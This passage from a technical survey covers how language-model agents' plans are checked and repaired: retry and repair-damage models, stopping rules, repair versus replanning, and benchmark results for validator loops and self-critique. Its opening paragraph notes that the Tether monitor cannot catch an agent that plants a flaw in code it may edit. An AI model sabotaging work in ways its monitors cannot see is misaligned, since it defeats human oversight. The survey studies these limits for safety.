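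The test figures probably overstate how well the policy works. Sistla and colleagues refined it on runs from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones, so new kinds of work may produce more false alarms. The figures also exclude runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not follow in detail. The policy can't catch an agent that plants a flaw in a program it is allowed to edit, because no data moves anywhere it shouldn't. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgment about content that no formal monitor can make.

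## When repair helps and when it should stop: models of the repair loop

A checker can stop every forbidden action and still leave the task undone, so progress depends on what the system does after a rejection. The five main kinds of repair each need different information. The examples below use the earlier Blocksworld task, in which B starts on A, the goal is on(A, C), and B must never be on C.

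| Repair | Example | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | The model writes another proposal from the same prompt | Only that the checker rejected the last one |
| Local edit | stack(B, C) becomes put-down(B), and the rest of the plan stays | Which part is at fault, and what could replace it |
| Insertion of a missing step | unstack(B, A) and put-down(B) go in before pick-up(A) | The unmet precondition, and an action that makes it true |
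| New plan from the current state | The model drops its plan and starts from where the blocks are now | The current state and the goal |
| Substitution by the checker | A rule runs put-down(B) in place of stack(B, C) | A safe alternative that somebody wrote or computed beforehand |

In a long plan, the hard part of a local edit is finding everything the fault affects. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, solve this for hierarchical plans, which break a large task into smaller ones. Their program, SHOPFixer, records which earlier action produced each fact that a task relies on. When something unexpected removes a fact, SHOPFixer uses this record to find the first task that needed it. It then restarts planning from that task's parent in the hierarchy, without changing the steps already executed.

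Language-model agents rarely keep such records, and the visible error may be a consequence of an earlier one. Song and Cai (2026), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, model how errors spread through the graph of an agent's decisions. Their method, ReCore, selects the connected group of decisions whose correction would reduce that spread the most, and gives the model only that group to repair. In their tests, the model recovered from errors as well as it did when given the whole graph, and used up to 7.4 times fewer tokens per successful repair.

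### Repeated attempts

The simplest model of the loop treats every attempt as a new draw. Suppose each attempt is valid with probability p, whatever happened before, and the checker makes no mistakes. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 30% after one attempt, 76% after four and 94% after eight. The eighth attempt adds 2.5 percentage points.

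Real attempts are not independent. The same model gets nearly the same prompt each time, so if it misread the task once, it will probably do so again. Tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.6 for half of the tasks and 0 for the other half. The average is still 0.3, but eight attempts now solve just under 50% of the tasks, because the later attempts go mostly to tasks that the model can't solve. Any variation in p between tasks lowers the success rate. Feedback can raise it, since a good error message may make the second attempt better than the first. The formula is therefore a rough guide to a loop with feedback, and it can overestimate or underestimate the success rate.

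If the model never proposes a valid action, p is 0 and the formula gives 0 for every k. A sound checker only selects among the proposals it receives. If a task requires a step that the model never proposes, the checker will correctly reject every attempt, even if the system allows 100. The system then needs a hint about the missing step, a substitute action or help from a person.

A large retry budget is safe only when the checker is sound, because a faulty checker may accept an invalid proposal on any retry. If a checker accepts 20% of invalid proposals and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of eight invalid proposals is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%.

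### When repair does damage

Repair can also ruin a valid plan. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses four probabilities to describe a loop in which both the checker and the repairer make errors. The values in the last column are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Probability | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance, ρ₀ | The checker accepts an invalid plan | 20% |
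| False rejection, ρ₁ | The checker rejects a valid plan | 10% |
| Repair, α | A repair makes an invalid plan valid | 25% |
| Damage, β | A repair makes a valid plan invalid | 30% |

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 plans, 700 are valid. The checker rejects 240 of the 300 invalid plans and 70 of the valid ones, and only the rejected plans go to repair. Repair fixes 60 of the rejected invalid plans but makes 21 of the rejected valid ones invalid, so the number of valid plans rises from 700 to 739, a gain of 3.9 percentage points.

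Now suppose 900 of the 1,000 plans are valid. The checker rejects 80 invalid plans and 90 valid ones. Repair fixes 20 and damages 27, so one more round removes 0.7 points. If V is the share of valid plans, the change in one round is

(1 − V)(1 − ρ₀)α − Vρ₁β.

With these values, the net benefit of repair is zero at V = 0.20/0.23, or about 87%. The same repairer and checker help when V is lower and do harm when it is higher.

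Wu and colleagues apply this reasoning to single plans in a method called VRR-Stop. Let b be the probability that the current plan is valid, given all the checker's verdicts so far. One more repair changes this probability by (1 − b)α − bβ, which is positive only if b is below α/(α + β). In the example, this limit is 0.25/0.55, or 45%. When 700 of 1,000 plans are valid, a rejected plan is valid with probability 70/310, or 23%, so VRR-Stop repairs it. When 900 are valid, the probability is 90/170, or 53%, so VRR-Stop submits the plan despite the rejection.

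Like acceptance by default, overruling the checker may suit an answer to a math problem, but not a check that guards payments.

If a checker never rejects valid plans, only invalid plans go to repair, so the second term of the formula disappears. In the case with 900 valid plans, another round then adds 2.0 points instead of removing 0.7. As long as the loop stops at the first acceptance, even a poor repairer can't lower the share of valid plans.

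Soundness alone does not ensure this, because a sound checker never accepts an invalid plan but may reject a valid one. A validator such as VAL makes neither error if the description of the world is correct. Cautious monitors such as Tether reject some harmless actions. If a repair then turns a wrongly rejected plan into an invalid one, the invalid plan won't run, but the agent has lost a good plan and may use up its budget looking for another.

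### Tests of the stopping rule

VRR-Stop has to estimate all four probabilities. It asks a judge model for eight votes on each plan and updates b by Bayes' rule. It infers the judge's error rates from the pattern of repeated votes, and it estimates α and β from at most 300 labeled pairs, each containing a plan before and after repair. A symbolic checker gives the same answer every time, so its error rates can't be inferred from repeated votes and have to come from labeled examples too.

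The main experiment used a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 500 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. To make repair harmful, Wu and colleagues corrupted the copy of the problem that the repairer received. In one case, they changed "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes", while the judge still saw the original.

| Rule | Valid answers at the end | Average number of repairs |
|---|---|---|
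| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Repair until most votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize the gain of 60.6 points over five fixed repairs, but that baseline is weak because it keeps rewriting answers that the judge has already accepted. The check-and-repair cycle stops at acceptance, so the second row is the closer comparison, with a gain of 3.2 points. The gain over no repair is 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

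Repair helped when the problem was uncorrupted. In the first round it fixed about 42% of invalid answers and damaged 2% of valid ones, and five fixed repairs raised validity from 74.0% to 87.5%. VRR-Stop reached 84.5%, three points less, because it stopped early. Five rounds would have brought validity to about 94% if the first-round rates had held, but the share of invalid answers that repair fixed fell to 3% by the fifth round. Wu and colleagues suggest that repair fixes the easy errors first, so later attempts face harder ones. The retry formula does not account for this dependence between attempts. In a case like this, the first few rounds provide most of the benefit of retrying.

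A better judge doesn't make up for a bad repairer. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a model trained to score reasoning steps accepted 10.9% of invalid answers and rejected 11.8% of valid ones. Repair fixed 2.0% of invalid answers and damaged 61.7% of valid ones. Since 79.8% of the answers were valid at the start, these rates imply that repairing only the rejected answers would still lower the share of valid answers by about five percentage points in the first round.

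The stopping rule fails when the judge can barely tell valid answers from invalid ones. Llama-3-8B accepted 39% of valid answers and 36% of invalid ones. VRR-Stop estimated the judge's false-rejection rate at 8%, but the true rate was 61%. It therefore gave rejections far too much weight and kept repairing answers that were already valid. Validity fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. A simpler fallback, VRR-Guard, replaces the current answer only if a new one gets at least five more votes than it, out of eight. Validity under VRR-Guard was 79.3%, about the same as with no repair.

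These are small models from 2024, and most of the tests were designed to make repair fail, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. In the one setting with tool calls over several turns, repair fixed 4.8% of invalid plans and damaged 3.7% of valid ones, and no stopping rule made a measurable difference. The repair-loop model implies that a developer should measure α and β before choosing a retry budget. A rising acceptance rate can't replace those measurements, because the judge may be accepting more invalid plans.

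### Is repair cheaper than planning again?

A plan can also break partway through, for example when an airline cancels a flight after the agent has booked the hotel. The agent can then patch the old plan or make a new one from the current state. Patching seems to take less work, since most of the plan is still valid.

Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, studied planning with preconditions and effects, as in Blocksworld. They proved that modifying an old plan is, in the worst case, no easier than planning from scratch, even when the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. A planner could start from an empty plan with no goals and add the goals one at a time, modifying the plan after each addition. If every such modification were easy, planning from scratch would be easy as well.

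Keeping as much of the old plan as possible can be harder than planning from scratch, because the program must also choose which steps to keep. Nebel and Koehler found planning problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, but for which deciding whether a new plan can keep a given number of the old steps is NP-complete. No efficient method is known for NP-complete problems.

Worst-case results do not rule out faster repair on ordinary problems. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) compared replanning with adapting the existing plan, and found that adaptation preserved more of the plan and could be faster. Goldman and colleagues confirmed both advantages on more than 700 problems in three planning domains.

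Repair can be preferable even when it saves no computation. Nebel and Koehler point out that preserving old steps makes sense if dropping a planned step is itself undesirable. Fox and colleagues call the similarity between the old and new plans "plan stability" and argue that it is valuable in itself. For example, if a manager has approved an itinerary and colleagues have arranged meetings around it, every change means more work for them.

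### A threshold for repairing, replanning or giving up

Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, combines these considerations in one model. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI, and published the theory in November 2026. It describes a plan of n actions, some of which depend on others. A disruption makes some actions impossible. Its depth d is the share of the plan that consists of broken actions and everything that depends on them. The agent has three options, with these payoffs:

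- repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σD_R(d)
- new plan: V − c_P − σD_P
- abandon: W

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. The terms c_R and c_P are the penalties for computing a repair and a new plan. D_R and D_P count the actions each one removes from or adds to the old plan. The stability penalty σ is the burden that each unit of change places on other people or programs. W is the value of the alternative, such as handing the task to a person.

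Tewari assumes that the effort of repair, its loss of quality and the number of changes all start at zero and rise with the depth of the damage. Tewari also assumes that repair never changes more than a new plan would and that, leaving stability aside, repairing a completely destroyed plan is no better than starting again. Under these assumptions, the advantage of repair over a new plan is positive at depth zero and falls steadily as depth increases, so it can reach zero at most once. The best policy is therefore to repair damage up to a threshold depth. If a new plan is worth at least W, the agent should replan beyond that depth. If a new plan is worth less than W, the agent should repair as long as repair is worth more than W, and otherwise abandon the goal.

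With Tewari's baseline values, which are chosen and not measured, the choice between repairing and replanning depends heavily on the stability price σ. The plan has 30 actions, a new plan costs 3 units, and repair costs rise to 6 units of computation and 8 of lost quality when everything is broken. The agent should replan once the damage affects more than about 32% of the plan if σ = 0, or about 65% if σ = 0.25. From σ = 0.67 upward, repair is better than a new plan at every depth of damage.

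The number of actions that need rechecking after one breaks depends on the plan's structure. If a random action breaks in a plan of n actions, the expected number to recheck is 1 + R/n, where R counts the pairs of actions in which one depends on the other, directly or through intermediate steps. In the four-step Blocksworld plan, each step depends on all the earlier ones, so R is 6 and the expected number is 2.5. If the four steps instead formed two independent chains of two, the expected number would be 1.5. The formula gives the worst case, since a replacement action with the same effects would leave the later steps intact.

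As language models make new plans easier to produce, c_P approaches zero. If σ is also zero, the threshold approaches zero too, and the agent should replan after every disturbance. In this model, the only remaining reason to keep a damaged plan is that somebody else relies on it. This suggests treating a first proposal differently from an approved plan. The agent can freely rewrite a proposal that the checker has just rejected and no person has seen, because nobody relies on it. Once a person has approved the plan, each change should carry a penalty.

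Tewari extends the model to repeated disruptions by assuming that every repair makes the plan slightly more awkward to maintain, a penalty called patch debt. If each revision also carries a fixed penalty, the agent should tolerate small mismatches between the plan and the world, even though it would no longer choose that plan from scratch. After enough repairs it should rebuild the plan, provided that patch debt can exceed the extra penalty for rebuilding. Repairs that simplify the plan would violate the assumption that every repair adds patch debt.

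Measuring the damage before acting also takes effort, which is worthwhile only if its depth might lie on either side of the threshold. When damage is almost always deep and a new plan is better than giving up, the agent may as well replan at once.

### What the travel and delivery data support

Tewari checked the propositions on thousands of randomly generated cases and found no violations. These checks test the mathematics, not whether real agents meet the assumptions. Tewari relies on two earlier studies for evidence that repair changes less than replanning. Tewari reports that in one of them, by Fox and colleagues, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions in one set of runs on a planning domain called DriverLog-Time, while replanning changed 66.0%.

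The other study, *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares three travel planners on finished itineraries in which flights, hotels or attractions become unavailable. The tests covered 500 cases with one disruption, 125 of which had no solution and called for a refusal, and 200 solvable cases with two or three disruptions at once. In LLM-Z3, a language model extracts the traveler's requirements and a solver then builds a new itinerary. IPyHOPPER repairs a hierarchical plan without a language model. In the third system, based on iTIMO, a language model edits the itinerary directly. For the two systems that use a language model, the figures below are for the Gemini 3.8 Flash versions. Edits and the share of the itinerary kept are averages over successful repairs.

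| System | One disruption: success | Edits | Kept | Two or three: success | Edits | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Z3, new plan | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| IPyHOPPER, hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| iTIMO, local edits | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

With one disruption, replanning and hierarchical repair succeeded equally often, but repair changed far less of the itinerary. Replanning succeeded more often when there were several disruptions. Tewari presents this as the predicted switch at greater depth. The pattern fits, but Yuan and colleagues used different itineraries for the different combinations of disruptions and did not match them for difficulty. Replanning's advantage also depended on the language model. When LLM-Z3 used DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.8 Flash, it solved fewer of the multiple-disruption cases than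 IPyHOPPER. The solver also had no instruction to preserve the old itinerary, so the comparison doesn't show how few changes a new plan would need.

Token use and running time did not track the number of edits either. With multiple disruptions, the iTIMO system used an average of 67,631 tokens per case and LLM-Z3 used 1,594. IPyHOPPER's median run took 2.3 seconds, but 12 of its 200 runs hit the 300-second limit.

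Only the iTIMO system had a language model make the repair, as agents do in the check-and-repair cycle. When a flight, a hotel and an attraction became unavailable at the same time, iTIMO succeeded in 19 of 50 cases with Gemini and 32 of 50 with DeepSeek. LLM-Z3 with Gemini, which used a solver to search for a valid itinerary, succeeded in 46 of 50.

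## Experiments on planning problems with exact models

The specification of a Blocksworld task defines it completely. Blocks have no properties beyond the facts in the state, and nothing happens except what the action rules describe. So the checker's record always matches the actual state, the rules can't differ from what someone intended, and nobody else can move a block between the check and the action. A checked agent fails only if the model doesn't propose a valid plan within its budget. Planning problems are therefore the cleanest test of the check-and-repair cycle, but also the most favorable one.

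Most of the experiments use VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox published in 2004. VAL replays a plan against the PDDL files and accepts all valid plans and no others, so a system that executes only accepted plans has perfect conformance by construction. The experiments measure how often the language model finds an acceptable plan, how many rounds it takes, and how much it costs.

Classical planners can solve these tasks without a language model. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran the classical planner Fast Downward on 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, and it solved all of them, taking 0.12 seconds on average. The tasks are useful because anyone can grade the answers exactly. Researchers also use a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names, so that an action called "succumb" might require a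 fact called "pain object". The new names don't affect a classical planner, but they prevent a language model from relying on training text about stacking blocks.

### LLM-Modulo

In the LLM-Modulo design of Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model writes a candidate plan and a set of critics checks it. Hard critics, which can include VAL, test whether the plan is correct, for example whether preconditions hold, the timing is consistent and resources suffice. Soft critics assess style or a user's preferences, and may also be language models. Each critic can have a translator that converts the plan into the form the critic needs, such as a timeline.

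A controller collects the objections and writes the next prompt. It may pass on one objection at a time, summarize them all, or steer the model towards a different kind of plan. The loop ends once all the hard critics accept the plan. People help write the domain model once per domain and help clarify each problem, but they don't take part in the rounds of repair.

With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the system solved 82% of Blocksworld tasks. GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of 600 such tasks from a single prompt. The system also solved 70% of tasks in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, but only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld. VAL checked plans equally well there, but the model rarely produced a valid one.

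Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that a classical planner can need far less computation on problems it can handle. They recommend their design for problems that no planner's input language can fully express, but where separate critics can still check separate requirements.

### Travel plans and calendars

Scheduling tasks come closer to that description. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM-Modulo on four kinds: travel itineraries with a budget, trips through several cities with fixed stays and limited flights, meetings with friends across a city, and appointments that fit several calendars. The critics were the code that the benchmarks supply for grading answers.

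In one example, a traveler wanted three days in Myrtle Beach for at most $1,400. GPT-4o-mini returned an itinerary, and the critics found two faults. The trip was shorter than the room's minimum stay, and the breakfast on day 3 was invalid or not in the data. The next prompt repeated the task and the plan, listed both faults and asked for a corrected version.

The table shows the share of tasks solved from a single prompt and after up to ten rounds.

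| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries (180 tasks) | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trips through cities (1,600) | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meetings (1,000) | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendars (1,000) | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every model improved on every task, with gains that ranged from under 6 points to almost 37. Scores on harder tasks stayed low. On the 200 trips with ten cities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 8 correct answers to 15, and GPT-4o went from none to 6.

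Even on these benchmarks, the reliability of an accepted answer depends on the critic. The original calendar grader compared each answer with one stored solution, although some tasks had several, and Gundawar and colleagues had to correct it. In the meeting task, the goal is to see as many friends as possible, but the critic they describe tests only whether each planned meeting is feasible, so a plan could pass even if it left out a friend who could have been met.

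Changing how the system proposed plans, while keeping the critics' rules the same, brought large further gains. Deleting options that a critic had already ruled out, such as rooms whose minimum stay was too long, raised GPT-4o's success on itineraries from 21.1% to 36.1%. Asking GPT-4o-mini for several candidates at a time and exploring them as a tree raised its success on calendars after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%.

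### The cost of a round

In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which write a long hidden chain of thought before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues tested an early version, o1-preview, with and without a sound verifier. The model alone solved 97.8% of the 600 small Blocksworld tasks, so they ran the comparison on harder sets. They stopped after at most ten rounds, or earlier if further rounds added little or became too expensive.

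| Test set | Solved alone | Solved with verifier | Rounds | Cost alone | Cost with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps (110 tasks) | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | $52 | $139 |
| Sokoban (55) | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | $43 | $203 |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices (50) | 64% | 94% | 10 | $27 | $56 |
| Travel itineraries (180) | 10% | 65% | 10 | $68 | $432 |
| Trips through ten cities (200) | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | $131 | $535 |

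The total cost rose two- to sixfold, but the number of solved tasks also rose in most rows. The cost per solved task fell from $2.00 to $1.29 in Blocksworld, barely changed for itineraries, at just under $4, and rose from about $6 to $8.50 in Sokoban.

The retry formula for independent attempts predicts 85% for Blocksworld and 61% for Sokoban after seven rounds. The actual result was higher in Blocksworld, which suggests that the model used the error messages, but much lower in Sokoban. Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares, and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. A validator can report that a later push is impossible, but its message doesn't identify the earlier, legal push that trapped the box.

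The smaller o1-mini solved 1 of the 110 Blocksworld tasks alone and 11 after four rounds. A weak proposer can still be better value where tasks are easy to guess. On the calendar tasks, o1-mini alone solved 94% for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini, in a loop of up to 50 rounds with a verifier, solved 97% for $2.48, and every answer it returned had passed the check.

### Self-critique against a sound verifier

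If a model could check its own plans, nobody would need to write a symbolic verifier. But Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, suspects that many reported successes at self-correction depended on a hidden verifier. In some, a simulator detected the errors. In others, a person who knew the right answer kept prompting the model until it gave that answer, so the person was responsible for the success.

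*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains, with up to 15 rounds per problem. Either GPT-4 or a sound program judged the answers, and the program's feedback varied in detail. The domains were Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, the Game of 24, and graph coloring. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it must color the points of a network so that no two connected points match.

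| Domain | Single prompt | Self-critique | Sound verifier, bare rejection | Sound verifier, first error | Sound verifier, all errors | 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% |

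Self-critique lowered the success rate in three of the four domains. In a separate test of its judgment, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colorings. A loop with such a judge discards correct answers and moves on to worse ones until time runs out. In Blocksworld, the only domain where self-critique helped, GPT-4's judgments were less one-sided. It rejected 15% of valid plans and accepted 19% of invalid ones.

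GPT-4's written criticisms were also unreliable. They referred to connections that did not exist in the graph and were wrong about whether preconditions held. Such errors can lead the next attempt away from a correct answer.

These results come from one model and from the same research group as LLM-Modulo. The Google DeepMind paper *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports much better self-critique with models from October 2024. The prompt gives the model the PDDL domain file and tells it to imitate a validator. For each action, the model must look up the preconditions, decide whether they hold, and write out the next state.

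On 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% without critique and 85.5% with self-critique. When the model judged each plan five times and took the majority verdict, it solved 89.3%. With feedback from VAL, it solved 91.5%, so self-critique provided most of the improvement that VAL did. The difference was larger on tasks with up to seven blocks, where the model solved 79.5% with self-critique and 92.7% with VAL.

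Having the model imitate the validator accounted for nearly all the benefit. On a validation set of problems with up to seven blocks, the full prompt raised the success rate from about 56% without critique to 79.5%. Removing the domain file lowered it to 74.4%. When Bohnet and colleagues also removed the three numbered steps, it fell to 64.0%, and when they then dropped the instruction to verify each action, it fell to 57.5%, close to the rate without critique. The method also needed a capable model. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller tasks but didn't help the small open model Gemma 2 in Blocksworld.

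The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A model judges a plan far better when it simulates the rules step by step than when it gives its opinion. But the most frequent remaining error in the DeepMind experiments was accepting an invalid plan. The system can detect the failure when a loop with VAL runs out of rounds, but an agent will execute a bad plan that a judge model has accepted. Majority voting reduced these errors but increased the number of model calls per 1,000 problems from 6,300 to about 14,000. This method already requires a domain file, which VAL can use to do the same check without calling a model.

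### How much the checker should explain

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* concludes that detailed feedback matters little, because in most domains a bare rejection did about as well as a list of errors. With 100 problems per domain, differences of one to four points could easily be due to chance. Blocksworld is a clear exception, with 60% success after a bare rejection and 87% after a report of the first error.

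The difference may come from how much the error messages help the model find a repair. "This makes 12, not 24" confirms that an expression is wrong but gives no clue to a better one. A message about an unmet precondition gives a fact that the model must make true, which often suggests the missing step. In graph coloring, the message identifies two connected points with the same color, but recoloring one of them may create a new conflict elsewhere.

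Listing every error was no better than reporting only the first in any of these domains. Gundawar and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o-mini on calendar scheduling, reporting the first error worked about as well as listing them all, while rejecting a plan without explanation was consistently worse. A checker for planning tasks can therefore stop at the first error and explain it with little loss in performance.

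In the last column of the table, the system discards the failed plan and sends the original prompt again, and the verifier picks out any correct answer. With 15 attempts, this scored 68% in Blocksworld, compared with 60% for a bare rejection, even though the rejection prompts included all the earlier failures. With 25 attempts, it matched or exceeded every form of feedback outside Blocksworld. The prompt also stays short, whereas one that contains the whole history grows with every round. This method works only before execution begins, because an agent partway through a task has already changed the world and can't start again from the original prompt.

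Feedback is useful only if the model can follow it. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, tested whether models can do so on finite-state machines, which list a plant's possible operating states and the permitted moves between them. A fault puts the plant in one of these states, and the model must propose a path back to normal operation. The system checks every move in the path against the list of permitted moves. If a move isn't listed, the system prompts the model again, up to five times, and tells it to avoid the paths that have failed.

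Vyas and Mercangöz generated 20 random machines for each of ten combinations of size and density, ranging from 4 states and 4 moves to 25 states and 300 moves. GPT-4o's first path was valid in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the size, and GPT-4o-mini's in 70% to 100%. Both found a valid path for every machine within the five retries allowed. A version of Llama 3.2 with about three billion parameters did much worse. On the largest machines, its first path was valid in 25% of cases, and retries raised this only to 30%. It averaged 3.6 retries and 37 seconds per task, while GPT-4o took about 4 seconds. Most of the retries repeated a path that had already failed, although the prompt told the model not to.

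The perfect final scores are less impressive than they look, because the shortest path was usually only two or three moves long and a simple search program would find it at once. Vyas and Mercangöz also used abstract graphs as their machines and did not derive them from real plant data, alarms or safety interlocks.

In a second experiment, the same researchers had language models set the power of two heaters, one of which was cooled by a fan. No exact table of transitions was available, so the models had to estimate temperatures. One model's estimate was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds because it used a single crude step to solve the heat equation. In simulation, even with checks and new prompts, the best language model had about three times the average error of an ordinary thermostat-style controller.

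### Agents that act without a gate

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared checking a whole plan before the agent acts with having the agent act step by step. Their benchmark has 50 tasks, ten in each of five domains. Three domains are old: Blocksworld, Logistics, and Gripper, in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. The two new domains concern traffic on computer servers and patients in hospital wards. Two of the ten tasks in each domain have no solution. The language models saw only English descriptions, while VAL checked every action against a hidden PDDL model.

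In the offline setting, the model wrote a complete plan or declared the task impossible. Four models with six ways of prompting produced 1,200 such episodes. In the online setting, the same models worked as agents in three designs and produced another 600 episodes. An agent could look at the current state without changing it, take an action, or declare the task finished or impossible. Attempting an impossible action ended the episode.

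| Model | Best offline result | ReAct agent | ReAct agent with a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.0% | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% |

The figures are for the 40 solvable tasks. Every model did much worse as an agent than when planning offline, even though acting gave it more options. An agent could have fetched the full description with four calls, written the same plan as the offline system, and carried it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this strategy would do at least as well as offline planning if the budget of calls is large enough, which it was for every successful offline plan.

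The agents committed to one action at a time, and only 7.3% of their actions followed a fresh query of the state. In 58% of the episodes in which an agent acted, it never queried the state at all. The instructions advised agents to query the state when unsure and warned that an impossible action would end the episode. In each of the three designs, 66% to 68% of the episodes on solvable tasks ended because the agent tried an action whose preconditions were not met.

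In the design with a judge model, a second call to the same model reviewed every proposed action. The judge saw the same history as the agent and could not query the state. Episodes ended in an impossible action about as often with the judge (66%) as without it (67%). But each rejected proposal used up a call, so 15.0% of episodes ran out of budget, compared with 0.6% without the judge. The judge also raised token use by 80%. In the third design, the agent wrote itself short lessons after badly formed calls, which did not improve success either.

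Offline, the choice of prompt mattered less than the choice of model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%, but with only 40 tasks, no such gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Tree of Thoughts, a method that has the model explore and score several partial plans, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rate for three of the four models.

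Models reported that a task had no solution in only 32 of 360 episodes on unsolvable tasks (8.9%). Of the 22 correct answers offline, 13 came from a single task in which neither gripper could ever pick anything up. Models wrongly called a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 episodes. The reasoning model o1-preview had done better in the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, but it identified only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks and wrote a full, necessarily invalid plan for 54% of them. VAL rejects every plan for such a task, but a series of rejections doesn't prove that no plan exists. A check-and-repair loop therefore uses its whole budget on the task unless the model gives up or another program proves that the task is impossible.

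In the environment used by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, VAL checked each new action together with the sequence executed so far, and the episode ended if the check failed. A symbolic gate would make the same check, but it would return the unmet precondition to the agent and let it continue. The researchers recommend such a gate but did not test one, and they note that whether agents would recover behind it remains an open question. The Blocksworld results with first-error feedback give some reason for optimism. The repeated rejections in the judge-model design are a reason for caution, since an agent that does not change its approach will still exhaust its budget, even though the gate keeps the rejected actions from being executed.

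The study also provides little evidence about current models. It deliberately used 2024-generation models that don't reason at length before answering, since the prompting methods it tested were designed for them. It ran each configuration only once. It also ended each episode at the first mistake, which is harsh on agents that could have learned from it.

### Reasoning models with and without a checker

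*Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ordinary models with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025. Its system translates the PDDL files into English, checks each plan with VAL and allows up to five rounds of refinement. A goal recognizer also infers from each plan's actions which of several goals the plan seems designed to reach. If the inferred goal isn't the intended one, the system includes the discrepancy in the next prompt.

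| Model | Blocksworld alone | Blocksworld with feedback | Mystery alone | Mystery with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 69.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.8% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.1% | 100% | 43.3% | 65.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 had almost no room for improvement on ordinary Blocksworld, but feedback raised its score on the disguised version by 22 points. The two weaker models improved greatly on the ordinary version and barely at all on the disguised one. Repair thus helped most where a model failed often but could already produce valid plans.

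The exact size of these gains is uncertain. In a second comparison on Blocksworld, Zhang and colleagues report 65.0% for Claude 3.5 alone and 94.7% with feedback. They do not explain why these figures are about ten points higher than in the first comparison. The translation into English accounted for half of the improvement in the second comparison. They did not measure how much the goal recognizer contributed.

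In another experiment, the loop continued after finding a valid plan, in search of the shortest one. The share of shortest plans rose from 50.7% to 54.7%, but the share of valid plans fell from 71.3% to 63.2% because later revisions broke plans that had worked. The model of repair predicts this damage, and a system could avoid it by keeping the last accepted plan as a fallback.

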